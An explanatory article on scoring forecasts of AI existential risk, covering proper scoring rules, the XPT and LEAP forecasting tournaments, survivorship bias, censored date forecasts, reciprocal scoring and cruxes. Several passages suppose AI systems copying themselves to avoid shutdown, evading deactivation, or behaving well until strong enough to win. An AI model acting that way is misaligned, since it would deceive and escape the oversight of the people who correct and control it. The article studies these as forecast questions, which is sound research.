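# Scoring Forecasts About AI and Judging Estimates of Existential Risk

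## What is a forecast score, and why is AI risk hard to score?

Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. Researchers, forecasters and the heads of AI companies publish widely different probabilities that advanced AI will cause this, or will at least kill a large part of the world's population. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reported that in September 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". In May and June 2026, experts on the LEAP panel gave a median of 2% for an AI catastrophe by 2050. In September 2026, AIRO, a dashboard that collects forecasts from AI models, showed 6% for the same date.

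These numbers are estimates of different things. An interviewer asked Amodei for his "p(doom)", the popular name for the probability that AI ends in disaster. Axios explains the term as the chance that AI destroys humanity, but Amodei did not specify a death toll or a date. He also gave the other 75% to things going "really, really well". That leaves no probability for anything in between, so the two figures are hard to read as a forecast of any defined event. A year later, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cited the same interview for a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. The time frame, at least, is not in the Axios report.

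The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting and runs large surveys of forecasters, produces both LEAP and AIRO, and both define the event precisely. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a paper from the institute, defines an AI catastrophe as AI directly causing the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. AIRO uses nearly the same threshold. The 2% and 6% estimates therefore concern roughly the same event by the same date, but the 2% is the middle answer among human experts, while the 6% is the midpoint of answers from four AI models, which ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

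Estimates from individual public figures vary even more. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists probabilities of doom from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy (99.99%), Elon Musk (around 20%) and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton (10% to 20%). Yann LeCun, who founded the company AMI Labs, considers any number a wild guess and thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Axios notes that some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society.

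Anyone deciding which of these people to listen to would normally check how their earlier forecasts turned out. This check requires questions with clear answers and a way to score the forecasts.

### Questions, resolution and calibration

People can't score a forecast until they agree on what happened, so forecasting tournaments write down in advance what will count as a yes. The later ruling by those criteria is called the question's resolution. One tournament asked when an AI system would have written three *New York Times* bestsellers. Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run it, said in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that the AI had to do most of the writing with minimal human input, and that either this had to be known or a panel had to decide that it had happened.

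Karger's team spent about six months on the definitions for the questions about catastrophe. The existing literature used "risk from AI" for anything from people finding AI annoying to human extinction, and two forecasters with different events in mind can give different forecasts without really disagreeing.

Once enough questions have resolved, one can check a forecaster's calibration, meaning whether events she gave a 20% chance happened about 20% of the time, events she gave a 70% chance happened about 70% of the time, and so on. This takes many forecasts, because a single event given a 20% chance will either happen or not, and neither outcome shows that 20% was wrong. A forecaster can also be well calibrated without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. If a fifth of a courier's parcels arrive late, a clerk who tells every customer there is a 20% chance of delay is perfectly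 calibrated, but customers can't learn from him whether their own parcel is more likely to be late than any other.

### Two scores

Each forecast is scored separately, and a forecaster's record is the average of those scores. Most scoring uses one of two formulas. In both, *p* is the probability the forecaster gave the event, and *o* is the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

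Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Log score = −ln(the probability given to what actually happened)

Lower is better for both. Suppose one clerk gives a 20% chance that a parcel will arrive late, and a second clerk gives 60%.

| Forecast of lateness | Brier, if late | Brier, if on time | Log, if late | Log, if on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 1.61 | 0.22 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.92 |

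Both formulas rightly favor the second clerk if the parcel is late and the first if it is on time. They differ in how they treat confident mistakes. A Brier score can't go above 1, however wrong the forecast, but a log score has no upper limit. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinitely bad log score, and their average stays infinitely bad however well they do later.

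Both formulas share a property that matters more than this difference. They are *proper*, meaning that forecasters can expect their best score by reporting what they believe. For the Brier score the proof is short. Say the clerk believes that the chance of lateness is *q* but reports *p*. With probability *q* the parcel is late and the score is (1 − *p*)². Otherwise it is *p*². The score to expect is then

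*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²

= *p*² − 2*pq* + *q*

= (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The second term depends only on the clerk's belief, so the stated forecast doesn't affect it. The first term is zero when *p* equals *q* and positive otherwise, so stating any probability other than the one the clerk believes makes the expected score worse. A clerk who believes 20% can expect a score of 0.16 after saying 20% and 0.32 after saying 60%.

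The plain distance between *p* and *o*, without the squaring, lacks this property. Under that formula, the clerk who believes 20% can expect a score of 0.32 for saying 20%, but only 0.20 for saying 0%. This rewards people for rounding their forecasts to 0% or 100%, and a tournament that used the formula would fill up with such forecasts. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) write in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that a forecaster's best strategy in a well-designed tournament should be to report a best guess about the true answer.

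This is only true on average. The clerk with worse judgement often gets the better score on a single parcel, so it takes a long run of parcels to tell skill from luck.

### Superforecasters and domain experts

Researchers have used scores of this kind to identify unusually good forecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) uses "superforecaster" for two groups. Most finished in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. The rest did very well on Good Judgment Open, a public website for geopolitical forecasts. They answered questions such as who would win a foreign election, where the price of gold would go, or whether protests would break out in some country, and they remained more accurate than other people over several years of such questions. It is much less clear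 whether this advantage carries over to questions about technology or about dates decades away.

Domain experts are chosen for their knowledge of the subject, regardless of their forecasting record. For its largest study of existential risk, the Forecasting Research Institute approached people in academic labs, companies and think tanks who worked on AI, climate change, biological risk or nuclear risk, and publicized the study through professional networks. About 500 people applied, and research assistants identified which of them were experts. Karger calls the resulting group a convenience sample because it consists of people willing to give four months to a forecasting project.

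### The tournament of 2022

That study was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, roughly half superforecasters and half experts. Everyone gave probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from several causes by 2030, 2050 and 2100, and answered at least some of 45 shorter-run questions.

The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts without seeing anyone else's. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and could revise their forecasts after discussion. In the third stage, the organisers merged the teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other. In the fourth, each team read other teams' forecasts and arguments and could revise once more. Participants also explained their reasons in writing, producing over five million words by Karger's estimate.

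The institute held money in escrow for bonuses in 2024 and 2030, to go to the participants who were most accurate, under a proper scoring rule, on questions that had resolved by then. It also paid for persuasive written arguments. Neither reward gives people much reason to be accurate about 2100, since few people care about a small payment at the end of the century. For questions that distant, participants could instead earn money by predicting what the other superforecasters and experts would answer. Stating their own probability of extinction earned them nothing, yet the tournament's report concentrates on those beliefs, so its best-known numbers have not been tested by any scoring rule.

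The medians for AI come from a post by Rose Hadshar and the institute. "Extinction" includes any fall of the world's population below 5,000, and "catastrophe" means that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. The expert medians include only AI specialists, 30 for catastrophe and 29 for extinction. The superforecaster medians come from 88 people.

| AI causes | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
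|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

For 2100, the AI experts' median probability of catastrophe is between five and six times the superforecasters', and their median probability of extinction is about eight times as high. The ratio for extinction is larger for earlier dates, reaching 200 for 2030, although both probabilities for that year are tiny. These gaps matter even when they are only a few percentage points, because an analyst who multiplies each probability by the harm the disaster would cause will get answers that differ by the same factor.

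Another pair of XPT figures often cited with these, 6% and 1%, gives the experts' and superforecasters' median probabilities of human extinction by 2100 from *any* cause. The two pairs are easy to mix up. Karger himself applied the 6% and 1% to AI in an interview, after giving the right numbers earlier in the same conversation.

The tournament offers some evidence that experts aren't simply gloomier about everything. On extinction from natural causes such as asteroid impacts, experts and superforecasters gave virtually the same answer, about 0.004%. Karger attributes this to geology and astronomy, which supply a base rate (a known past frequency) for such events. AI has no such base rate, and arguing did little to close the gap between the two groups. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, few participants changed their minds, even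 among the most active and with money on offer for persuading others. Far more experts than superforecasters dropped out. Karger considers that a big problem for measuring persuasion and a smaller one for the final medians, since those who stayed had barely changed their forecasts.

People still use the tournament's results. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), a study of whether faster science is worth its dangers, treats the tournament's pandemic forecasts as the gold standard. It argues that nothing better is feasible but acknowledges that the forecasts may be wrong.

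The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), began in June 2025. It sends monthly surveys to 339 experts from industry, academia and policy, including highly cited computer scientists, economists and technical staff at the leading AI companies. Superforecasters and members of the public also answer the surveys, so Murphy and colleagues can compare the groups and track how their views change.

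### Four obstacles

LEAP and the XPT can both score their short-run questions in the ordinary way. The trouble starts with the ones about catastrophe.

AI risk is hard to score partly because the forecasts look so far ahead. Only 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known outcomes when the Forecasting Research Institute published its first check on accuracy, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, and the next batch won't resolve until 2030. Calibration also has to be measured over many similar cases, and an AI catastrophe by 2100 is a single event. If the event is extinction, nobody will be left to score the forecasts, so any score ever recorded will come from a world where extinction didn't happen and the lowest forecast scores best. Finally, policy can change the outcome, possibly in response to the forecast itself. If someone gives a high probability and no catastrophe follows, the forecast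 may have been wrong, or it may have helped prevent the catastrophe. Karger and colleagues want forecasts to help prevent disasters, and they say it would be "poor form" to celebrate predicting one that could have been averted.

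## How much can outcomes reveal about a small probability of catastrophe?

Suppose someone could check the XPT's forecasts about AI in 2100. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by then, and the median AI expert gave 3%. Call them the low forecaster and the high forecaster, and assume that one of the two probabilities is correct.

If humanity is still around, the low forecaster gave 99.62% to what happened and the high forecaster gave 97%. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio, the factor by which an observer should shift the odds between them:

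0.9962 / 0.97 = 1.027

If humanity survives to 2100, an observer who found both forecasters equally credible in 2022 would then give the low forecaster a 50.7% chance of being the right one. Surviving past the tournament's first deadline, 2030, would be even weaker evidence. The median forecasts of extinction by then were 0.0001% and 0.02%, so survival would favor the low forecaster by a factor of only 1.0002. Extinction by 2100 would be much stronger evidence, favoring the high forecaster by a factor of 7.9 (0.03 / 0.0038), but nobody would be alive to use it.

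### How many trials it would take

One event can't separate these forecasters, so suppose that many planets like Earth develop AI independently of one another, and the forecasters give every planet the same 0.38% and 3%. The likelihood ratios multiply across planets, so their logarithms add, and the logarithm of each ratio is the gap between the two log scores. Each planet that survives favors the low forecaster by 0.0267, while each one that dies out favors the high forecaster by 2.066, enough to cancel about 78 survivals.

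Take odds of 20 to 1 as the standard for a fairly confident verdict. That requires a total lead of ln 20, or about 3.00. The average lead per planet depends on who is right:

If 0.38% is right: 0.9962 × 0.0267 − 0.0038 × 2.066 = 0.0187, and 3.00 / 0.0187 ≈ 160 planets

If 3% is right: 0.03 × 2.066 − 0.97 × 0.0267 = 0.0361, and 3.00 / 0.0361 ≈ 83 planets

Even then, the odds reach 20 to 1 only on average. If the low forecaster is right and there are 160 planets, there is a 54% chance that all of them survive, which gives odds of 71 to 1 in the low forecaster's favor. There is a 33% chance that exactly one dies out, which lowers the odds to about 9 to 1. In the remaining one in eight cases or so, two or more die out, and the evidence is useless or favors the wrong forecaster.

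The Brier score makes the two forecasters look even more alike. On a planet that survives, the low forecaster scores 0.00001 and the high forecaster 0.0009, on a scale from 0 to 1. By the formula in the previous section, whichever forecaster is right has an expected lead of (0.03 − 0.0038)², or about 0.0007 per planet. This lead doesn't translate into odds, so it is fairer to compare the Brier and log scores by how often each puts the right forecaster ahead. Over 150 planets, the high forecaster has the better log score if at least two planets die out, but the better Brier score only if at least three do.

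| Chance that the wrong forecaster leads after 150 planets | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| If 3% is right | 6% | 17% |
| If 0.38% is right | 11% | 2% |

The Brier score's weakness is that it is lenient toward forecasts that are too low. In *The problem with the Brier score*, Jewson gives the example of an event that happens one time in a thousand. A forecaster who calls it impossible gets a better Brier score on average than one who says 1 in 400. Jewson thinks the second forecast is obviously better and wants meteorologists to stop using the score. Karger and colleagues recommend log scoring for tournaments on existential risk, partly because it is more sensitive to differences among low probabilities.

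Seismologists have this problem even though earthquakes recur. In *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) compared two forecasts for the cells of a map. One gave each cell a 0.1% chance of an earthquake, and the other gave a third of that. They calculated how often 10,000 independent cells would be enough to choose between the forecasts, counting a lead only if its confidence interval excluded zero. When 0.1% was the true rate, the Brier score was inconclusive 79% of the time and the log score 70%. When the lower rate was true, both were inconclusive in about 85% of cases. Serafini and colleagues recommend doing this calculation before looking at any data, to see whether the data could distinguish the forecasts.

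Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, get far larger numbers. They compare a forecaster who always knows the true probability with one who is just as good but never goes below 1%. Showing that the first is better would take about a hundred million forecasts with the log score, and a trillion with the Brier score. Much of this is due to the set-up, in which the two forecasters answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. Only one question in a hundred bears on the difference between them, and luck on the others obscures it. If both answered the same questions, most of that luck would cancel, and around a hundred thousand forecasts would be enough for the log score. That is still more than a human forecaster could hope to make, because the flaw shows up so rarely. It would take far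 fewer forecasts to tell apart two people who disagree about every planet.

### Many questions about one uncertainty

We can't observe 160 planets, and asking about this one more often, say every five years, would not make up for that. Each five-year forecast gives the probability that humanity, having survived so far, will survive the next period. The low forecaster's probabilities have to multiply to 99.62% by 2100 and the high forecaster's to 97%, so survival through every period would favor the low forecaster by a total factor of only 1.027, however many periods the century is divided into.

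Asking about many outcomes provides more evidence only if they don't all depend on the same thing. Suppose a tournament asks, for each of 160 countries, whether AI will cause a catastrophe there. The low forecaster gives each country a 0.38% chance and the high forecaster gives each 3%. If the outcomes are independent and no country has a catastrophe, the results favor the low forecaster by 71 to 1. But suppose both forecasters think everything depends on one fact, such as whether people can control very capable AI systems, so that a catastrophe happens either in every country or in none. Then the first country's outcome determines the other 159, and the absence of a catastrophe in all 160 favors the low forecaster by only 1.027 to 1.

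Most real sets of questions fall somewhere in between, and it is hard to say where. Serafini and colleagues warn that their approximate confidence intervals become less reliable as scores in different cells become more correlated. Treating a tournament's AI questions as independent will therefore overstate how much can be learned from their outcomes.

### Only survivors can grade

Even a proper scoring rule doesn't reward honest forecasts of human extinction, because nobody would be left to grade them if extinction happened. A forecaster who knows this need only consider the score if humanity survives. Under the log score, that is a penalty of −ln(1 − *p*), where *p* is the forecast probability of extinction. The penalty is lowest at *p* = 0, even for a forecaster who believes the risk is 30%.

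*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) examines the opposite problem, in which people look at forecasts only after a disaster. For example, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official over the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people, though the scientists were later acquitted. The paper's simulation of 10,000 cases compared an ideal forecaster with an "extremist" whose forecasts were all deliberately far too high. The ideal forecaster's average error was 0.64 over all cases, compared with 2.51 for the extremist. But among the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist's average error was lower, at 1.16 compared with 1.35. Grading forecasts only after disasters therefore favors people who always predict disaster. People who never predict it gain a similar advantage when forecasts are graded only after survival.

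*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends grouping cases by the probability the forecaster gave instead of by what happened. For example, one would take all the events given a 3% chance and count how many occurred. This is good advice for earthquakes and recessions, but it can't work for extinction, because the cases we can count never include one in which extinction occurred.

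Survival also skews what people can learn from the past. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) gives a toy model in which a catastrophe has probability *P* and humans survive it, or still evolve after it, with probability *Q*. By Bayes' rule, the chance that people who exist will find the catastrophe in their own past is *PQ* / (*PQ* + 1 − *P*). If *P* is 50% and *Q* is 10%, this chance is 9%, so survivors who estimated the risk from their own history would greatly underestimate it. Applied in full, the same effect would remove even the 1.027, since anyone alive in 2100 will see that humanity survived, whichever forecaster was right.

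We can get around this problem for some natural hazards. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* does so by using the date Earth formed. If cosmic catastrophes often destroyed planets, most observers would live on planets that formed early. Earth formed rather late, so such catastrophes are probably rare. This argument works only for hazards that have existed for billions of years, so it can't be applied to AI.

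### Smaller disasters and near misses

Smaller events are more common and leave survivors, so their frequency can sometimes be used to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor, who are sceptical about AI forecasts, accept this kind of reasoning for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how frequency falls with size, so they can estimate how often much larger impacts occur without having seen one.

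Counting serious accidents can reveal much more than survival alone. Suppose both forecasters agree that each serious AI accident has an independent 1% chance of escalating to extinction. The low forecaster's 0.38% then implies about 0.4 serious accidents by 2100, and the high forecaster's 3% implies about 3. If accidents occur at random at those average rates, no serious accidents by 2100 would favor the low forecaster by about 14 to 1, compared with 1.027 to 1 from survival alone. Three or four accidents that stopped short of extinction would strongly favor the high forecaster.

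All of this depends on the one-in-a-hundred figure. For asteroids, physics links the frequency of small impacts to that of large ones. For AI, the link is an assumption about how disasters grow, and forecasters may disagree about exactly that. Someone who gives a high probability of catastrophe might expect a dangerous system to behave well until it is strong enough to win, so a century without accidents before then would not reassure them. Someone who gives a low probability might expect many accidents, each prompting better safeguards and none coming close to extinction. Karger and colleagues point out that short-run forecasts help only if the events they cover are actual precursors of the catastrophe. Using near misses as evidence also requires judging how close they came.

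### Scoring a date that hasn't arrived

Outcomes reveal more about forecasts of dates, because these usually put substantial probability on the next few years. Suppose that at the start of 2027, Ana and Ben each forecast when human-level AI will arrive. Ana spreads her probability evenly over the next ten years, 10% for each, and Ben spreads his evenly over the next fifty, 2% for each. Their forecasts are scored at the end of 2030, and human-level AI hasn't arrived.

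Statisticians call this outcome right-censored because the grader knows only that the date is later than 2030. Two tempting ways of handling this wrongly favor Ana. One is to wait and grade only events that have happened. Ana beats Ben in every world where human-level AI arrives by 2030, so a grader who looks only at those worlds will always find that the earlier forecast was better. The other is to treat the scoring date as the arrival date. Ana's median date is the end of 2031 and Ben's is the end of 2051, so Ana seems to be off by one year and Ben by 21, even though four years without human-level AI are evidence against Ana's forecast.

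Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026) show in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* how badly the first method can fail. They simulated 10,000 products that break down after about six months on average. One forecaster gave the correct distribution for each product, and another had the same information but systematically predicted breakdowns too early. After four months, about 21% of the products had failed. When only those products were counted, the forecaster who predicted too early got the better score, 0.237 against 0.315 (lower is better).

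Their remedy is to cut off the forecast at the same point as the outcome. The probabilities Ana and Ben gave for the years after 2030 are combined into a single answer, "later", to which Ana gave 60% and Ben 92%. An ordinary proper score then works. The table uses the log score and a yearly version of the score that Taggart and colleagues favor for collections of simulated forecasts. The yearly version takes the Brier score for "it has arrived by now" at the end of each year and adds up the scores for the four years.

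| Outcome by the end of 2030 | Ana, log | Ben, log | Ana, summed Brier | Ben, summed Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet arrived | 0.51 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Arrived in 2029 | 2.30 | 3.91 | 0.90 | 1.73 |

Ben leads if nothing has happened and Ana leads if something has, as they should. Four years without an event favor Ben by a factor of 0.92 / 0.60, or 1.53. That is modest, but far more than the factor of 1.027 from a century without extinction.

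Taggart and colleagues prove that scores built this way are proper for the years before the cut-off. The scores don't measure the accuracy of forecasts for later years. If a third forecaster, Cleo, agreed with Ben through 2030 and gave the remaining 92% to "never", she and Ben would get the same score.

This also limits which summaries a grader can use. Medians and ranges between percentiles still work, as long as any value beyond the cut-off counts as "later". Ana's and Ben's medians would therefore tie in 2030. Average dates don't work, because two forecasts can agree up to the cut-off and still have different averages, and no score based on the record so far can reward both forecasters for stating their averages truthfully. Surveys whose answers are meant to be checked should ask for percentiles or for probabilities by given years rather than expected dates.

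Which forecaster scores best can also depend on the scoring date. In the simulation, a well-informed forecaster who predicted breakdowns too late beat a less informed, unbiased one when Taggart and colleagues set the cut-off at six months, but lost when they set it at twelve. Someone whose forecasts of AI dates score best in 2030 may not score best in 2040, even if both scores are sound.

Finally, the cut-off mustn't depend on how close the event seems. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to cut-offs that vary at random, but its proof requires that the cut-off give no information about when the event will happen beyond what the forecasters already know. An organiser who ended a survey early because human-level AI looked imminent would break that condition. Fixing the scoring date when the forecasts are made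 avoids the problem.

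## What can be scored in place of the catastrophe?

Forecasts of 0.38% and 3% would score almost the same after a century of survival, so researchers have looked for things they can score much sooner. They can check how well people predict the answers of other skilled forecasters, look for nearer events that would change people's minds about the catastrophe, or score predictions about AI over the next year or two. Each method easily produces a score, but it is hard to work out what that score implies about the risk.

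### Predicting other forecasters

Reciprocal scoring pays forecasters for predicting each other's forecasts. An organiser recruits people with strong track records, splits them into two teams that can't communicate, and asks everyone the same question. Each person's prize depends on the squared distance between their answer and the other team's median. If the other team's median is 3% and you say 5%, your penalty is 0.02², or 0.0004. The penalty doesn't depend on what happens in 2100, so the organiser can pay everyone as soon as the tournament ends.

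*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) uses a game to show when this should work. Three forecasters win a prize only if they all give the same number of pandemic deaths for the next century. They could say 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. All three answers are stable, because nobody gains by switching alone. But suppose two of the forecasters know that the third always does the modelling, and everyone expects careful modelling to lead to the same number. Then only 500 million can win, so the other two have to do the modelling as well. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* calls accuracy the Schelling point here, meaning the answer people settle on when they can't talk to each other.

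The paper also models forecasters who care about the truth as well as the prize. If α is the weight on the truth and π the weight on the prize, the best forecast is

(α × own best estimate + π × expected answer of the others) / (α + π)

A forecaster who expects the others to agree with her on average should report exactly what she believes. But if she believes the risk is 10%, expects the others to say 2%, and cares three times as much about the prize for matching them as about the truth, her best answer is 4%. Karger and colleagues argue that nobody has much reason to expect bias from a panel with a good track record. This argument is less reassuring for AI risk, where superforecasters and experts already know that they disagree.

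The rule also discourages people from using information that the other team lacks. Large teams reduce this problem for public information. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. Large teams don't help with confidential information, such as unpublished test results that an AI company's employee has seen.

### Two experiments

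Karger and colleagues first tried the method on questions whose answers could be checked. In June 2021, 1,284 people from an online survey pool predicted ten quantities for June 30, including Covid cases in New York, the price of oil and the temperature in Sydney. About a third, chosen at random, competed for $100 prizes to come closest to the actual outcomes. Another third competed to come closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. The rest could win the same prizes in a lottery.

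On a standardised measure of error, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 for people trying to predict the outcomes, −0.52 for people trying to match the panel, and −0.34 for the lottery group. The first two medians are statistically indistinguishable. On a second measure, which also included the forecasters' uncertainty ranges, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than ordinary scoring (−0.51 against −0.61).

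This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people forecast about as carefully as ordinary scoring does, but weaker evidence about forecasts for 2100. The 17 superforecasters on the panel were competing for prizes based on the real outcomes, so anyone trying to match them was indirectly trying to match reality, whereas on a question that can't resolve, both teams are only trying to match each other.

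The other experiment, in the summer of 2020, was closer to that situation. Two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of Covid, and how many would die under each of 13 policies or combinations of policies. The teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.83 (1 would mean identical rankings). They expected a combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to prevent the most deaths, over 40,000 that year.

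Later studies of similar policies partly supported the ranking. Their results matched the forecasters' view that limits on large gatherings did little, for example, but several found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters considered the best single policy. Karger and colleagues point out that the order in their question was stricter than most American ones. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 7 of 19 participants said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief, though the difference averaged only about 15%.

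Close agreement between the teams doesn't mean they were right. If both rely on the same misleading evidence, they will make the same mistake and still collect full prizes. In the Covid tournament, the pooled median forecast was 280,000 US deaths in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021. The actual figure for 2020 was just under 379,000, and the forecasters had given roughly a one-in-four chance to a toll at least that high. Deaths in 2021 had already reached almost 317,000 by late September. The payment rule could not penalise whatever part of this error the two teams shared, and the error came to light only because someone counted the deaths. A baseline that is too low needn't spoil a ranking of policies.

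Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, gives people with minority views less reason to hide them. People give their own answer and also predict how many others will give each answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted. Suppose 40% of a panel say that the risk of extinction from AI is above 1%, and everyone had predicted 25%. "Above" then earns ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47, while "below" earns ln(0.60/0.75) = −0.22, even though most people chose it. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions of the percentages. Karger and colleagues cite a study in which the method made answers to online surveys more honest. However, the theory assumes that everyone starts from the same prior beliefs, and the method rewards honest answers whether or not they are correct.

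### Who predicts their peers best

The XPT used peer prediction for its most distant questions, which also let researchers measure *intersubjective accuracy*, or how well each participant predicted the others' answers. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the participants who were best at predicting others' answers gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants who were very worried about AI overestimated how high others' long-range forecasts would be, and that their own forecasts about AI were especially extreme over the long range but not the short range.

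The scoring arithmetic may favour people who give low estimates, so better scores would not by themselves show that those estimates are more reliable. Suppose a group's median is 1%, one member believes 0.04%, and another believes 25%, each a factor of 25 from the median. Both assume that other people think more like them than they really do, and both misjudge the median by a factor of five. The first guesses 0.2% and the second guesses 5%. Their errors are 0.8 and 4 percentage points, so the squared-distance rule gives the second member a penalty 25 times as large, although both judged the group equally badly. The institute also found that people who gave high estimates for one risk tended to give high estimates for the others, so this advantage could appear for every source of risk at once.

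Scoring the guesses by ratios would fix that problem, but it would still favor people whose own estimates are near the median, because they can guess it from their own opinions. Intersubjective accuracy would count as evidence about extinction only if people who predict their peers well are also better at predicting events on questions of this kind. The 2021 experiment didn't test this, because it compared different prize rules rather than good guessers with bad ones.

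Karger and colleagues think the pattern fits people who look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when no result is likely to prove them wrong soon. That may be right, but it could be just as true of sceptics, whose errors about their peers are harder to see when the median is already close to zero. Overestimating how worried others are is still a mistake, and it is some reason to trust a person less on questions about people, such as how governments would respond to a warning. It matters much less when judging their views on whether anyone can control a very capable AI system. In their earlier paper on existential risk, Karger and colleagues recommend using intersubjective measures to supplement ordinary accuracy scores, which seems the right role for them.

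### Questions that would change minds

A crux is a nearer question whose answer would change someone's view of the distant one. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give the example of a forecaster who thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. She gives a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown, and if that happens she will raise her 20% to 28%. Her forecast if it doesn't happen, *x*, has to be consistent with the others:

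0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × *x* = 20%, so *x* = 15.7%

She therefore has a 35% chance of moving up by 8 points and a 65% chance of moving down by 4.3. On average these cancel out. They have to, because if she expected to end up higher she should raise her forecast now. A crux is valuable if the moves are large in either direction, and here the average size is

0.35 × 8 + 0.65 × 4.3 = 5.6 percentage points

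Rosenberg and colleagues use log scores for this instead of percentage points, because they often consider a move from 0.1% to 0.2% more significant than one from 15% to 18%. The forecaster's 20% forecast gives her an expected log score of 0.500 on the catastrophe question. Learning the answer to the crux first would lower her expected score to 0.490, while learning whether the catastrophe will happen would lower it to 0. The crux is therefore worth about 2% as much as knowing the outcome.

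Another test of a crux is whether resolving it would bring two people's estimates closer together. Suppose one person gives a 1% chance of extinction and another gives 40%, but both think extinction is 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely if it doesn't. They disagree about how likely that growth is, so by 2030, when they know whether it happened, they will nearly agree about extinction.

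A conditional tree arranges several cruxes in sequence, so that later questions depend on earlier answers. A Forecasting Research Institute project uses AI experts' forecasts to build the tree most informative about AI risk. A tree for the forecaster above might look like this, with invented numbers for the second question on each branch.

| AI copies itself and avoids shutdown by 2030? | Second question, for 2035 | Chance of this path | Chance of catastrophe |
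|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Developers have a reliable fix | 17.5% | 12% |
| Yes | They have no reliable fix | 17.5% | 44% |
| No | AI does most AI research | 19.5% | 30% |
| No | Humans still do most of it | 45.5% | 9.6% |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding the results gives the original 20%. Unlike separate cruxes, the tree shows which combinations of events would worry her most. But every extra level doubles the number of paths, so ten levels would require more than a thousand forecasts of catastrophe.

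In 2030 we can score only the forecaster's 35% with an ordinary scoring rule. Her 28% and 15.7% are forecasts of catastrophe by 2100, so they are as hard to check as her original 20%.

### Looking for the best cruxes

Rosenberg and colleagues spent April and May 2023 looking for good cruxes with 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were concerned about AI and were referred by the effective altruism community and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. This was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what would settle their dispute. The project defined an existential catastrophe as either extinction or a collapse that left fewer than a million people, or a tiny world economy, for at least a million years.

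The participants read background material, argued online, and held regular one-on-one calls in which they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. Over the two months, the sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Some of this small convergence was due to events in the news, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts credited the political response to AI risk.

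The two groups could state each other's best arguments well, so simple misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the gap. The organisers chose people because they disagreed, so the size of the gap isn't evidence about experts or superforecasters in general.

The project produced several dozen forecasting questions from about 250 ideas. The table gives some of the most informative ones that resolve by 2030. "Alignment" means getting AI systems to do what people intend. Each number is a separate median, so the rows don't always add up.

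| Question | Group | Chance of yes | Catastrophe by 2100, if yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers say their risk estimates have halved | Concerned | 20% | 6% | 32% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | Concerned | 11.5% | 40% | 19% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade deactivation | Concerned | 25% | 25% | 23% |
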